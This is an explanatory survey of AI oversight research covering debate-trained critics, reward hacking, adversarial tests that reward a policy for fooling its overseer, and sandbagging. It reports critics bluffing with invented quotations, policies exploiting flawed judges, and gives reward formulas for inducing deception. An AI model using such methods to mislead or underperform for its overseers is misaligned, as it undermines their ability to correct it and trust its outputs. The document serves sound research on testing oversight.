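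The 150-word limit on critiques seems to have been essential. In preliminary runs without it, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues add in a post about the experiment that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Even with the limit, some critiques used bold text and capital letters to insist that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained this way will fool the judge unless something restrains it. But the word limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly, and nobody has yet found a way to restrain misleading critics without also restraining honest ones.

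Kenton and colleagues do not need the critic to be honest, because a developer would deploy only the policy's first answer and discard the critic. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. This approach is reasonable as long as right answers still score higher than wrong ones after the critic has argued. But the trained critic would be a poor source of advice on whether an answer is right.

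### A weaker judge and a right of reply

To test debate with a judge that could not solve the problems itself, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its explanation to fewer than 50 words. They compared direct grading, debate with one critique, and debate in which the policy could reply to the critique. The judge stayed most accurate with the reply and least accurate under direct grading, and the policy's accuracy on new problems followed the same order. With the weakened judge and a reply, the policy was nearly as accurate as with the normal judge and one critique. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, which had already stayed accurate with one critique.

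The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the policy had misread the question, and the weak judge often accepted these claims. When the policy could reply, it used capital letters and accusations too, but the judge gave more weight to the mathematics. In one debate, the critic vaguely told the judge to look closely at a derivative. The policy replied that the derivative was standard and explained how it had used it, and the judge correctly accepted the answer.

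With the reply, the weak judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's but fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level for keeping the policy accurate, although a lower level also slows learning.

### Instructions to mislead

In another test, the researchers instructed the policy to give a wrong final answer and make it convincing. Early in training it did so, sometimes clumsily, as when one solution included a remark that the answer was supposed to be wrong. It then learned to ignore the instruction and, both with and without a critic, reached about the same peak accuracy as it had with ordinary instructions. The judge was good enough that it was easier to win by solving the problem than by hiding a mistake.

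With the weakened judge, the critic was also told to argue for whichever verdict was wrong. The critic invented errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The policy's peak accuracy was still about the same as in ordinary debate.

These results show that the reward can overcome an instruction. They provide much less evidence about a policy that had learned to deceive in earlier training, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because an instruction is a shallow source of bad behaviour.

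### Remedies that failed

Two methods without a critic did worse than direct grading. In one, the judge compared two solutions and gave the full reward to the one it preferred. The researchers hoped that seeing a right solution would make a wrong one less convincing, but the policy exploited this judge faster. When both solutions were wrong, one still got the full reward, and the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. In the other method, the policy had to write short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format interfered with the policy's mathematics.

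Letting the judge declare a draw, or using a critic that was not trained, gave results similar to or worse than direct grading. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to be trained with the policy, though they call these experiments preliminary.

They also tried to teach the critic to be right, keeping the solutions fixed and using the answer key in its reward. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly. The critic's main difficulty was therefore changing the judge's mind, not telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge may be too inconsistent for the critic to learn which arguments work, or its first impression may be too hard to change. If honest persuasion is hard to learn and bluffing is easy, a critic rewarded only for rejections will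 tend to bluff.

### Better answers from a harsher judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment that used Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct as both policy and critic on the harder problems from the MATH benchmark. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. In one version, the critic gave a single critique. In another, the policy replied to the critique and the critic then gave a final response.

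In this Qwen experiment, the critic learned to attack every proposal in strong, emotional language. In the longer version, it also learned to say at first that the proposal looked correct, then denounce it in its final turn, when the policy could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. Yet the policy's proposals became more accurate throughout, and ended up better than those of a policy trained by consultancy, though not as good as those of a policy trained on true answers.

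This can happen because training depends on which proposals receive higher rewards than others, and the judge can still rank proposals correctly when its scores are far too low. The Qwen experiment, like Wang's, reinforced attempts whose rewards were above the average of eight attempts at the same problem. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus that average, so if the critic lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, the advantages do not change.

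Suppose a policy makes two proposals, one right and one wrong, and the reward for each is the probability that the judge accepts it. The average true score is 0.5. The table counts a proposal as accepted if that probability is above 0.5.

| Situation | Reward, right proposal | Reward, wrong proposal | Judge's accuracy | Score gap | Advantage, right proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild critic | 0.90 | 0.40 | 100% | +0.15 | +0.25 |
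| Harsh critic | 0.30 | 0.05 | 50% | −0.325 | +0.125 |
| No critic, policy fools judge | 0.90 | 0.95 | 50% | +0.425 | −0.025 |
| Critic wins every time | 0 | 0 | 50% | −0.50 | 0 |

With the harsh critic, the judge rejects both proposals but still scores the right one higher, so training favours it. Without a critic, the judge is equally inaccurate, but training favours the wrong proposal. So neither the judge's accuracy nor the size of the gap shows whether a run improves the policy or makes it worse.

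A harsh critic still hurts training. The advantage of the right proposal is half what it was with the mild critic, so learning is slower and random variation in the verdicts matters more. If the judge gives a single yes or no for each proposal and accepts only 5% of them, there is a 66% chance that all eight attempts at a problem fail, in which case the policy learns nothing from that problem. The ranking can also reverse, because a right proposal that skips a step may be easier to attack than a wrong one that spells everything out.

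The Qwen result comes from one random seed, and the researchers worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy. When they used a second copy of Qwen as the judge, all the methods did about equally well because that judge was nearly perfect at the start. The critic still learned to make spurious attacks, but the judge's false rejections rose more slowly.

### Selecting critiques instead of training a critic

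Debate training is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a substitute in 2026 that changes no weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker Qwen model then gave the probability that each solution was right, given the text of the debate. The researchers could choose afterwards how strongly to optimise each side. To imitate a trained critic, they favoured the critiques that lowered a solution's score most, and to imitate a trained policy, they favoured the solutions that scored highest after criticism. With $J(a,c)$ for the judge's score of solution $a$ after critique $c$, the extreme case is

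$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c).$$

Even without training, this costs about $500 per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions. They came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean). The group chose questions that Sonnet usually, but not always, got wrong.

On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score without critiques led to higher scores but fewer correct solutions. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selection without critiques already raised accuracy by about 20 points, and the reply helped there too. On the proofs, the critique helped, but the reply lowered accuracy while raising the judge's scores. Giving the model more room to think before answering worked less well than debate on the programming questions and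 puzzles, but better on the proofs.

Favouring the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the tasks. The experiment was too small to detect a modest gain, and some programming questions did benefit. A follow-up analysis suggests that most of the improvement comes from averaging the judge's score over many critiques. Suppose a wrong program scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 after three critiques, and a right one scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The averages, 0.53 and 0.57, already put the right program first. Using only the most damaging critique of each widens the gap (0.1 against 0.5) but leaves the order the same. If the judge saw only one critique of each solution during training, the benefit of averaging would be lost.

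A critique can win without being accurate, as happened with one of the programming questions. The program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and it used the formula $NM(NM+N-1)$ for $N$ arms of length $M$. After a weak critique tried several cases and concluded that the formula worked in all of them, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The score fell to zero with a stronger critique, which claimed that for two arms of length 1 the formula gives 6 but the true answer is 4.

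The program does fail on this case, but the critique misstated the correct answer, which is 5. The first step reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The judge therefore reached the right verdict without checking the calculation properly. It might just as easily have believed a false counterexample to a correct program.

Sonnet was much stronger than the judge, so it is not surprising that it helped as a critic without being trained. Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic helps when it classifies answers better than the judge and the judge checks its claims. However, a policy in training could learn what a fixed critic misses. Selecting from a fixed set of solutions cannot reveal such learning, or tricks that spread from one question to the next.

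Trained critics may have a clearer advantage when something other than the judge verifies their claims. Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *RLAC* that critics trained with the policy work better than fixed ones for factual writing and code. An external validator checks each error the critic alleges, so the critic should get no reward for alleging a false one.

### Training debaters on hidden stories

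In an earlier experiment, described in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to argue for assigned answers to questions about short stories. Because the answers were assigned, the experiment did not test whether debate improves them. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had fine-tuned on human judgments, could read only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted.

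Training debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the same judge had no clear effect on it. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants quoted 70% less and repeated themselves. The debaters' success carried over to a different judge better than the consultants' did, which suggests the debaters had learned generally useful arguments rather than the weaknesses of one judge.

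Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time when it read arguments for both answers from consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. One-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that the judge benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both sides. With critiques, the judge already has the whole solution, and the critic has to add something by finding a flaw in it.

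### A game that worked in theory

Other researchers have tried to prevent misleading arguments by changing the rules of debate. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many parts that nobody can find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol for this problem with two players, a prover and an estimator. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw, only say how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it is simple enough to check.

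Suppose a prover says a housing bill has no loopholes and splits this into a hundred claims, one per clause. An estimator that cannot find the loophole might still give each clause a 3% chance of containing one. If these chances are independent, the main claim is only about 5% likely to be true. To raise that figure, the prover has to show that the estimator's probabilities for particular claims being true are too low. The proof that honesty is rewarded assumes that small changes in these probabilities have little effect on the main claim's probability, and that the players find nearly optimal strategies.

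In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to play this game on questions about long stories. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final small claims. The estimator learned from every round of debates, while the prover learned only from every fifth, so that the estimator could keep up. Training did not produce reliably truthful arguments. The players either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information.

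The second failure is possible because the estimator was trained to minimise the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is its probability and $y$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If 80% of the claims are true, an estimator that always answers 0.8 scores 0.16, compared with 0.25 for one that always answers 0.5. The score can therefore fall simply because the estimator has learned how often claims are true. Even before training, some apparently perfect scores in the experiment came from debates in which the estimator gave no valid probability.

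Guan and Hou argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, because gradient-based training is not guaranteed to find the strategies that the theory recommends. This is a real gap in the theory, but a 1-billion-parameter model may be unable to split claims about a long story sensibly under any rules, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger models.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Judge | Direction of error | Effect on accuracy |
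|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Too generous without a critic; roughly stable with a word-limited critic | Policy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% under direct grading |
| Qwen experiment | Competition mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | Increasingly harsh | Policy improved more than under consultancy |
| Arcadia Alignment (selection only) | Code, puzzles, formal proofs | Qwen3.6 35B | Too generous on code without a critic | Critique helped; reply helped on code and puzzles but hurt on proofs |
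| Arnesen and colleagues | Stories hidden from the judge | Fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo | Fewer errors overall after training | Judge gained 4 points; policy did not choose its answers |
| Guan and Hou | Questions about long stories | 1B estimator, with stronger models checking the last step | Exploited or uninformative | No reliable improvement |

The clearest disagreement is between the two mathematics experiments, in which critics had the same incentive but only one judge became much harsher. Critique length is the most likely explanation. Turns in the Qwen experiment could run to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, while the Gemini critic had at most 150 words. When Kenton and colleagues removed the 150-word limit, their critic also came to dominate the judge's decisions.

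The judges also differed in that the Gemini judge could reason at length. When the researchers removed that ability, bluffs fooled it much as they fooled the Llama judge. Speaking last may have helped the Qwen critic, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Gemini critic also spoke last in the main experiment.

The policy's starting accuracy may also matter. Kenton and colleagues think the Qwen policy had nearly mastered its problems before training, so much so that the researchers had to restrict its reasoning. If a policy is right 90% of the time, only one critique in ten has a wrong answer to expose, and in the rest a critic that must win will have to claim errors that don't exist. A policy that is right 65% of the time gives the critic more than three times as many real errors to learn from.

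The Qwen policy kept improving under a dominant critic, but a dominant critic made accuracy collapse in the Gemini runs that had no word limit. This difference is harder to explain. The Gemini critic won on almost every problem, which is close to the case in the last row of the two-proposal table, where the policy receives no useful reward. That would explain why learning stopped but not why accuracy fell. The policy and the critic shared weights, so training the critic to bluff may have damaged the policy, but nobody has tested this.

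The studies also differ on whether the critic needs training. A fixed critic was enough when Arcadia Alignment selected among finished solutions, but not in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, where the policy had many steps to adapt to it. A direct test would train the same policy once against a fixed critic and once against a learning one, with the same word limit and learning rate.

### Signs to watch for during a run

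A developer can detect most of these failures with a few hundred answers of known quality that are not used in the reward and are refreshed with the policy's latest outputs. The most informative measure is the average reward for right answers minus the average reward for wrong answers to the same problem. If this difference stays positive, training is probably still moving the policy towards right answers, even if the judge has become harsh. If it shrinks towards zero, the policy is losing its training signal, and if it turns negative, the run should stop.

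A developer can use the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers to tell whether the policy or the critic is fooling the judge. If the judge accepts more wrong answers, the policy is probably exploiting it. If the judge accepts fewer right answers after reading the critiques, the critic is probably exploiting it. A fall from 90% to 70% on 100 right answers is far too large to be chance. The developer can then shorten the critiques, let the policy reply to them, or use a judge that reasons more carefully before deciding.

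Some warning signs can be detected without an answer key. A program can search each solution for the passages the critic claims to quote, and any it doesn't find were invented. It can also count how often the critic concedes. If the policy is known to be right most of the time, a critic that never concedes is attacking correct answers. Other warning signs are shorter explanations from the judge and solutions that contain remarks in the judge's voice.

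The win rate is a limited measure of progress because it can stay level while both players change. Kenton and colleagues therefore also matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Their critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and their policy at about 40%, which was also when accuracy levelled off. A developer without an answer key could use such matches to judge when further training would help little. But the developer could not tell from them whether the players were getting better at mathematics or at persuading the judge, so someone would still have to read the transcripts.

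## Testing with a policy rewarded for fooling the overseer

When a training run ends with a small score gap, the overseer may be sound, or the policy may not have found its errors. If an overseer has an exploitable error and each run has a 30% chance of finding it, a single run would miss it 70% of the time, and three runs in a row would all miss it 34% of the time. In a real case studied by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, the policy never exploited the less accurate verifier, although empty symbols fooled that verifier in 24% of direct tests.

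Some policies also seem less likely to exploit errors than others. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit to study reward hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the group expected. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's gpt-oss models generalized it much more readily. If a Qwen 3 policy doesn't exploit an overseer's errors, that might therefore be evidence about Qwen 3 more than about the overseer.

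Almost any imperfect overseer can be exploited. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a reward unhackable if raising its average can never lower the average true score. They show that simplifying the true score, by leaving out terms or ignoring fine distinctions, usually does not produce an unhackable reward. Even an overseer that ranks every output correctly can fail their test. Suppose three housing bills deserve scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the aide gives them 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always writes the middle bill averages 1 on both scores. A policy that writes the best bill 40% of the time and the worst bill 60% of the time averages 1.2 with the aide but 0.8 on the true score. Ordinary training would probably go on to produce a policy that always writes the best bill, so nobody would notice the problem.

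### Trying to make the oversight fail

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed testing oversight by deliberately trying to make it fail. The testers train a policy to produce outputs that the overseer rates highly but the testers know are bad. They can tell because they have information the overseer lacks or can use a slower, more careful check. If a determined attempt to fool the overseer fails, the developer has better evidence that the oversight works than an ordinary training run provides.

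Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents this kind of test as the natural next step after planting flaws by hand. Models would learn to introduce flaws that are as subtle and as severe as possible. He warns that the choice of planted flaws matters a lot and that making them natural is difficult. A trained adversary at least produces flaws that get past the overseer, though they may not resemble an ordinary policy's mistakes.

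The test needs a second overseer to decide whether the adversary's outputs really were bad, and that overseer can be wrong too. But the second overseer has an easier job. It doesn't supply rewards for millions of outputs, so it can be slow and expensive, and the testers can pick failures that are easy to confirm. For instance, they might reward the policy for hiding an exemption for landlords named Smith in a housing bill. A text search would find the exemption, whatever the aide thought of the bill. The developer still has to assume that hiding this exemption is about as hard as hiding a harmful one, but that is a smaller assumption than trusting the aide outright.

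The regress can also occur over time. Chen et al. (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies adapt to each improvement in oversight, so an improvement can redirect or hide the exploitation instead of ending it. A test result therefore applies only to the overseer and policy tested, and the developer has to repeat the test when either changes.

Testers could also simply tell a model to mislead the overseer, as Sudhir and colleagues did to calculate their agent score difference. But when Kenton and colleagues instructed a policy to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction because right answers received more reward. An adversarial incentive instead gives more reward to answers that mislead the overseer.

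### The incentive in the Codenames study

Redwood's proposal inspired the adversarial incentive in *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*. The policy still earns the overseer's reward $R_o$, but it also gains when the reference overseer's reward $R_r$ is low. With $\alpha$ for the strength of the incentive, a formula that fits the study's description and results is

$$R = \frac{R_o - \alpha R_r}{1-\alpha} = R_o + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(R_o - R_r).$$

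When $\alpha = 0$, this is the ordinary reward. When $\alpha > 0$, lowering the reference reward by one point increases the policy's total reward as long as the overseer reward falls by less than $\alpha$ points.

Suppose a negligent overseer gives two clues a 6 each, but the guesser would pick three good words for the first and none for the second. Ordinary training rewards both clues equally. When the incentive to fool the overseer has a strength of 0.75, the first clue earns 15 and the second earns 24. The incentive therefore pushes the policy toward bad outputs that the overseer can't tell from good ones.

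The researchers designed the incentive to have two properties. One is that the reward does not change when the overseer and the reference overseer agree. An earlier version lacked this property, and training went worse even with a flawless overseer. A plain $R_o - \alpha R_r$, for example, could have this effect because at a strength of $\alpha = 0.75$ it would shrink every honest reward to a quarter of its size while the KL penalty stayed the same.

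The second property is that both rewards use the same scale. This is why the formula uses a reference overseer instead of the true score. Under consultancy and critiques, the reward grows exponentially with the number of words claimed. If each extra word doubles the reward, a correct three-word claim earns 8, while the true score is 3. Subtracting the true score would count the difference of 5 as successful deception, even though the overseer made no mistake. When the researchers tried using the true score, performance again got worse.

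When training with critiques, the reference overseer checks the policy's whole claim and ignores the critique. So the policy earns the extra reward when a false claim passes because the critic missed the flaw.

### Results by arrangement

The table shows how scores changed when the incentive's strength rose from 0 to 0.75. The best-of-eight columns come from the program that drew eight random clues and kept one with the highest reward. The table omits direct grading with a flawless overseer and consultancy with a flawless or lazy one, because the two rewards always match in those cases and the incentive has no effect.

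| Arrangement | Overseer | True score, trained policy | Overseer score, trained policy | True score, best of eight | Overseer score, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | Lazy | 3.06 → 2.71 | 2.40 → 2.30 | 2.85 → 1.58 | 2.18 → 1.56 |
| Direct grading | Negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 4.22 → 4.00 | 2.16 → 1.12 | 4.16 → 3.83 |
| Direct grading | Biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 4.26 → 3.94 | 2.24 → 1.16 | 4.20 → 3.85 |
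| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.10 → 2.04 | 2.16 → 1.09 | 4.16 → 3.83 |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.14 → 2.12 | 2.20 → 1.13 | 4.20 → 3.86 |
| Critiques | Flawless, lazy or negligent | 2.95 → 2.87 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 3.07 → 3.07 | 3.07 → 3.07 |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 → 2.40 | 1.90 → 2.12 | 2.25 → 1.16 | 4.21 → 3.86 |

Direct grading was the easiest to exploit. With the negligent overseer, the score gap grew from 1.44 to 2.27. A milder flaw could also be exploited. When the overseer skipped only one of the four bad words, a strength of 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 but the overseer score by only about 0.05, a drop that a developer who saw only the overseer score would hardly have noticed.

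The researchers could not get a visible effect under consultancy with the milder flaw. With two bad words skipped and a strength of 0.75, the true score fell by about 0.3 and the overseer score again fell by about 0.05. The two scores count different things under consultancy and critiques, so only the changes in each are informative.

With critiques and an overseer that judged each comparison correctly, the incentive had almost no effect. The true score dropped from 2.95 to 2.87, and the overseer and reference scores both rose very slightly, which the researchers said might be due to randomness. With the biased overseer, the true score fell from 2.60 to 2.40 while the overseer score rose from 1.90 to 2.12. This rise is surprising because the incentive should make the policy willing to give up overseer score. It may have happened because, if rejected claims earn nothing, an incentive strength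 of 0.75 quadruples the reward for a false claim that the overseer accepts. The policy would then have more reason to learn which false claims the overseer accepts.

With the incentive to fool the overseer, the true score rose at first and then fell, whereas without it the true score tended to level off under a flawed overseer while the overseer score kept rising. The researchers think longer runs might have produced larger effects under consultancy and critiques.

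The lazy overseer never overrates a clue, so the policy can't earn extra reward from overrated clues. It can only avoid giving clues that the overseer underrates. At a strength of 0.75, a clue with a true score of 4 that the lazy overseer rates 3 earns a reward of 0, while a clue that both overseers rate 2 earns 2. The policy therefore gave worse clues, and the overseer's accuracy in rating them rose from 49% to 66%. A tester who looked only at the true score would conclude that the policy had fooled this overseer, although the score gap had moved closer to zero.

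The lazy overseer also provides a check on the formula above. Its accuracy rose to 98% in the best-of-eight search, which matches the formula's prediction if clues rank the words in random order. Adding $\alpha(R_o - R_r)$ to the overseer's reward instead would give a prediction of about 59%.

### Why the search exploited more

Yoav and colleagues report that the search was much more sensitive to the incentive than the trained policies were, and suggest that the search may have been fitting noise in the embedding model. But the table shows no such difference for direct grading with a negligent or biased overseer, where both lost between 1.0 and 1.3 points of true score. The difference appears under consultancy, where the search lost about 1.1 points and the trained policies less than 0.4, and with critiques and a biased overseer, where the search lost 1.09 and the trained policies 0.20.

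These are the arrangements in which the policy has to make a claim as well as give a clue. The search finds the claim that earns the most for each clue, while the trained policies were still poor at making claims. Their poor claims would explain the pattern better than noise does, but not the result for the lazy overseer under direct grading, where the search also lost far more.

If this is right, consultancy gave no real protection against negligence or bias. With the negligent overseer, an adversary that chose claims well did as much damage under consultancy as under direct grading, and pushed the true score slightly below 1.2, the average for a random clue. With critiques, the search could not exploit the negligent overseer.

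*Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* describes an earlier experiment with the same kind of search. A small model wrote many solutions to competition problems, and a classifier trained from a weak model scored them. The test then selected the solution with the highest value of

$$(1-\epsilon)\,R_{\text{weak}} - \epsilon\,R_{\text{strong}},$$

where $R_{\text{strong}}$ came from a classifier built on a much better mathematics model. Dividing by $1-\epsilon$ shows that this selects the same outputs as the Codenames incentive with $\alpha = \epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, so a strength of 0.375 corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of about 0.27. For small values of $\epsilon$, the share of correct solutions fell a long way before the weak score moved noticeably.

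The adversary in that experiment only had to pick subtly bad solutions from a set, and writing them, as a policy must, is probably harder. The search may therefore overstate how well a policy of similar ability could fool the overseer, but it is still a useful warning of what a better policy might learn.

### Failures that the test could not reveal

Critiques did well partly because of the game, in which a critique can never be too persuasive. The reader who raised this objection thinks it helps explain why the incentive to fool the overseer had so little effect. The result therefore gives no reason to expect that critiques in ordinary language would do well on the same test.

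The incentive also applied only to the policy. The critic kept its usual reward, so the policy always faced an opponent rewarded for finding its mistakes. In the "harbour" example, a critic rewarded for letting the false four-word claim pass could keep naming "piano" against "ship", and the claim would pass every time. This limitation matters most when one model plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, because any tendency to mislead could then affect both the policy and the critic. A stricter test would give both the incentive and let them learn to cooperate against the overseer.

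A policy may also do less than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. The Codenames incentive looks for outputs that the overseer overrates, whereas a sandbagging policy only needs its work to look acceptable. The same reader proposed a different reward for this case:

$$R = -R_r + \lambda\,\min(0,\ R_o - \bar{R}_o).$$

Here $\bar{R}_o$ is a minimum overseer reward, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for falling below it. Suppose the minimum is 2. A clue with an overseer score of 2 and a true score of 0 earns 0, while a clue with an overseer score of 6 and a true score of 3 earns −3. This reward is higher for the first clue, whereas the Codenames incentive at a strength of 0.75 is higher for the second, by 15 to 8.

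The reader would set the minimum so that ordinary training afterwards does not restore the policy's normal performance. Ordinary training should correct a lazy policy if better work earns more, so a policy that stays bad has reached a point where the overseer does not reward improvement. The reader expected this test to expose the lazy overseer under consultancy, which the original incentive could not affect.

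The researcher who replied found the idea interesting but was unsure about the details. They asked whether catching sandbagging requires an example of the same base model doing better. In Codenames, the ordinary runs provide one. If the same base model reached 3.29 in one of them, a policy that scores 1 could clearly do better. On a new task, a developer would have no such example and could not tell whether a model was hiding its ability or lacked it.

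### Using what the adversary finds

Testers who find an exploitable error can use it to retrain the overseer. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that a search for outputs that fool leading reward models succeeded more than 80% of the time. The paper uses these outputs as new training examples.

An adversary can also take part in training from the start. Leike describes an OpenAI experiment on school mathematics problems. An honest prover tried to convince a small verifier of correct solutions, a sneaky prover tried to convince it of wrong ones, and the verifier learned to tell them apart. This was not a debate, because the provers never answered each other. People then had 45 seconds to judge the honest prover's solutions, and over successive training rounds they became more accurate and took less time. When the researchers instead trained a prover only to be correct,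 people's accuracy fell.

The training that produced this gain also left the prover well short of the mathematical ability the researchers could have drawn out of it. Leike suspects they should have let it think privately before writing a solution for the verifier. Retraining an overseer on what one adversary found gives little assurance about the next adversary, so the retrained overseer needs a new test.

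### Running the test and reading the plot

A developer should choose a task with a trusted reference overseer, keep the model, the data and the number of training steps fixed, and vary only the strength of the incentive, for example from 0 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.75. Several runs with different random seeds at strength 0 show how much the scores vary by chance. A best-of-n search over the same range takes much less compute and can reveal large errors before anyone trains a policy.

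The test also needs an overseer with a known flaw as a control. If rewarding the policy does not get it to exploit an error that the testers built in, a good result with the real overseer is weak evidence that the overseer is hard to fool, because the policy may just be bad at exploiting errors. The consultancy runs would have failed this check with the milder flaw.

For each run, the developer plots the overseer score on the horizontal axis and the true score on the vertical axis, then joins the points in order of strength. If the two scores use different scales, as in the critique runs, the reference score should replace the true score. With a flawless overseer under direct grading, every point lies on the diagonal, so any loss of true score lowers the overseer score by the same amount. A line that drops almost vertically means the policy became much worse while the overseer score barely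 changed. In the direct-grading run with the mild flaw, the policy lost 13 points of true score for every point of overseer score.

The most useful single number is the lowest true score among policies whose overseer scores fall within the ordinary variation between seeds. For example, ordinary runs might have overseer scores between 3.9 and 4.1 and true scores near 2.8, while a policy rewarded for fooling the overseer has an overseer score of 3.95 and a true score of 2.1. The developer could not have distinguished that policy from the others by its overseer score. Ordinary training may never produce such a policy, but the overseer would not prevent it from doing so.

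## Human overseers and tasks with no answer key

The legislative aide who scores housing bills is a person, unlike the judges in most of these experiments, and her task, unlike theirs, has no answer key. People and model judges make some of the same mistakes but also different ones, so results from one group apply only partly to the other. A developer can still estimate the aide's score gap by paying experts to check a small sample of outputs.

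### People who already know the model's answer

A person who scores a model's output often expects the model to be right and may look for reasons to agree with it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studies how this tendency affects oversight.

Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone. If these people had been catching the assistant's mistakes by questioning it, longer chats should have helped. But on the exam questions, chats averaged 4.5 turns when the final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second set of data, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia's team suspects that people answered the questions they knew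 and copied the assistant on the rest.

That strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the four-choice questions on a test, and the assistant is right 70% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. If she guesses on the rest, she scores 55%. If she copies the assistant on the rest, she scores 82%, which is 12 points better than the assistant, without evaluating any of its arguments. If the assistant knew everything she knows, she could not improve on its score this way. The evidence that people did this is indirect, because harder questions also lead to longer chats. On the questions about stories, the length of the chat made no difference.

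Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, which few participants could answer unaided. In the first, 192 people each discussed four two-choice questions with a GPT-3.5 model whose direct answer was right on three of them. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments made no clear difference overall, though this half did better on the questions the model got wrong.

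In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The lists were like critiques that suggest where to look without alleging a flaw, and experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-expert. Accuracy was 73% with the lists and 74% without them. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Later participants could earn a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer, but this did not prevent the increase in confidence.

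Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, and two scored higher than all 106 freelancers in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests the aide might judge a bill better if she studied it before reading the policy's case for it. A quick first impression is probably not enough, because the freelancers had all recorded one before they saw GPT-4's answer.

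In the published version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution that their negative results apply only to these simple methods. Neither experiment included a critic that named a specific flaw in the model's answer.

### People and models as judges of debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and weaker AI judges more directly. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies that most people know little about, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate. 507 people took part, some in a consultancy condition or in group discussions.

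People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (which may be due to chance), and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%.

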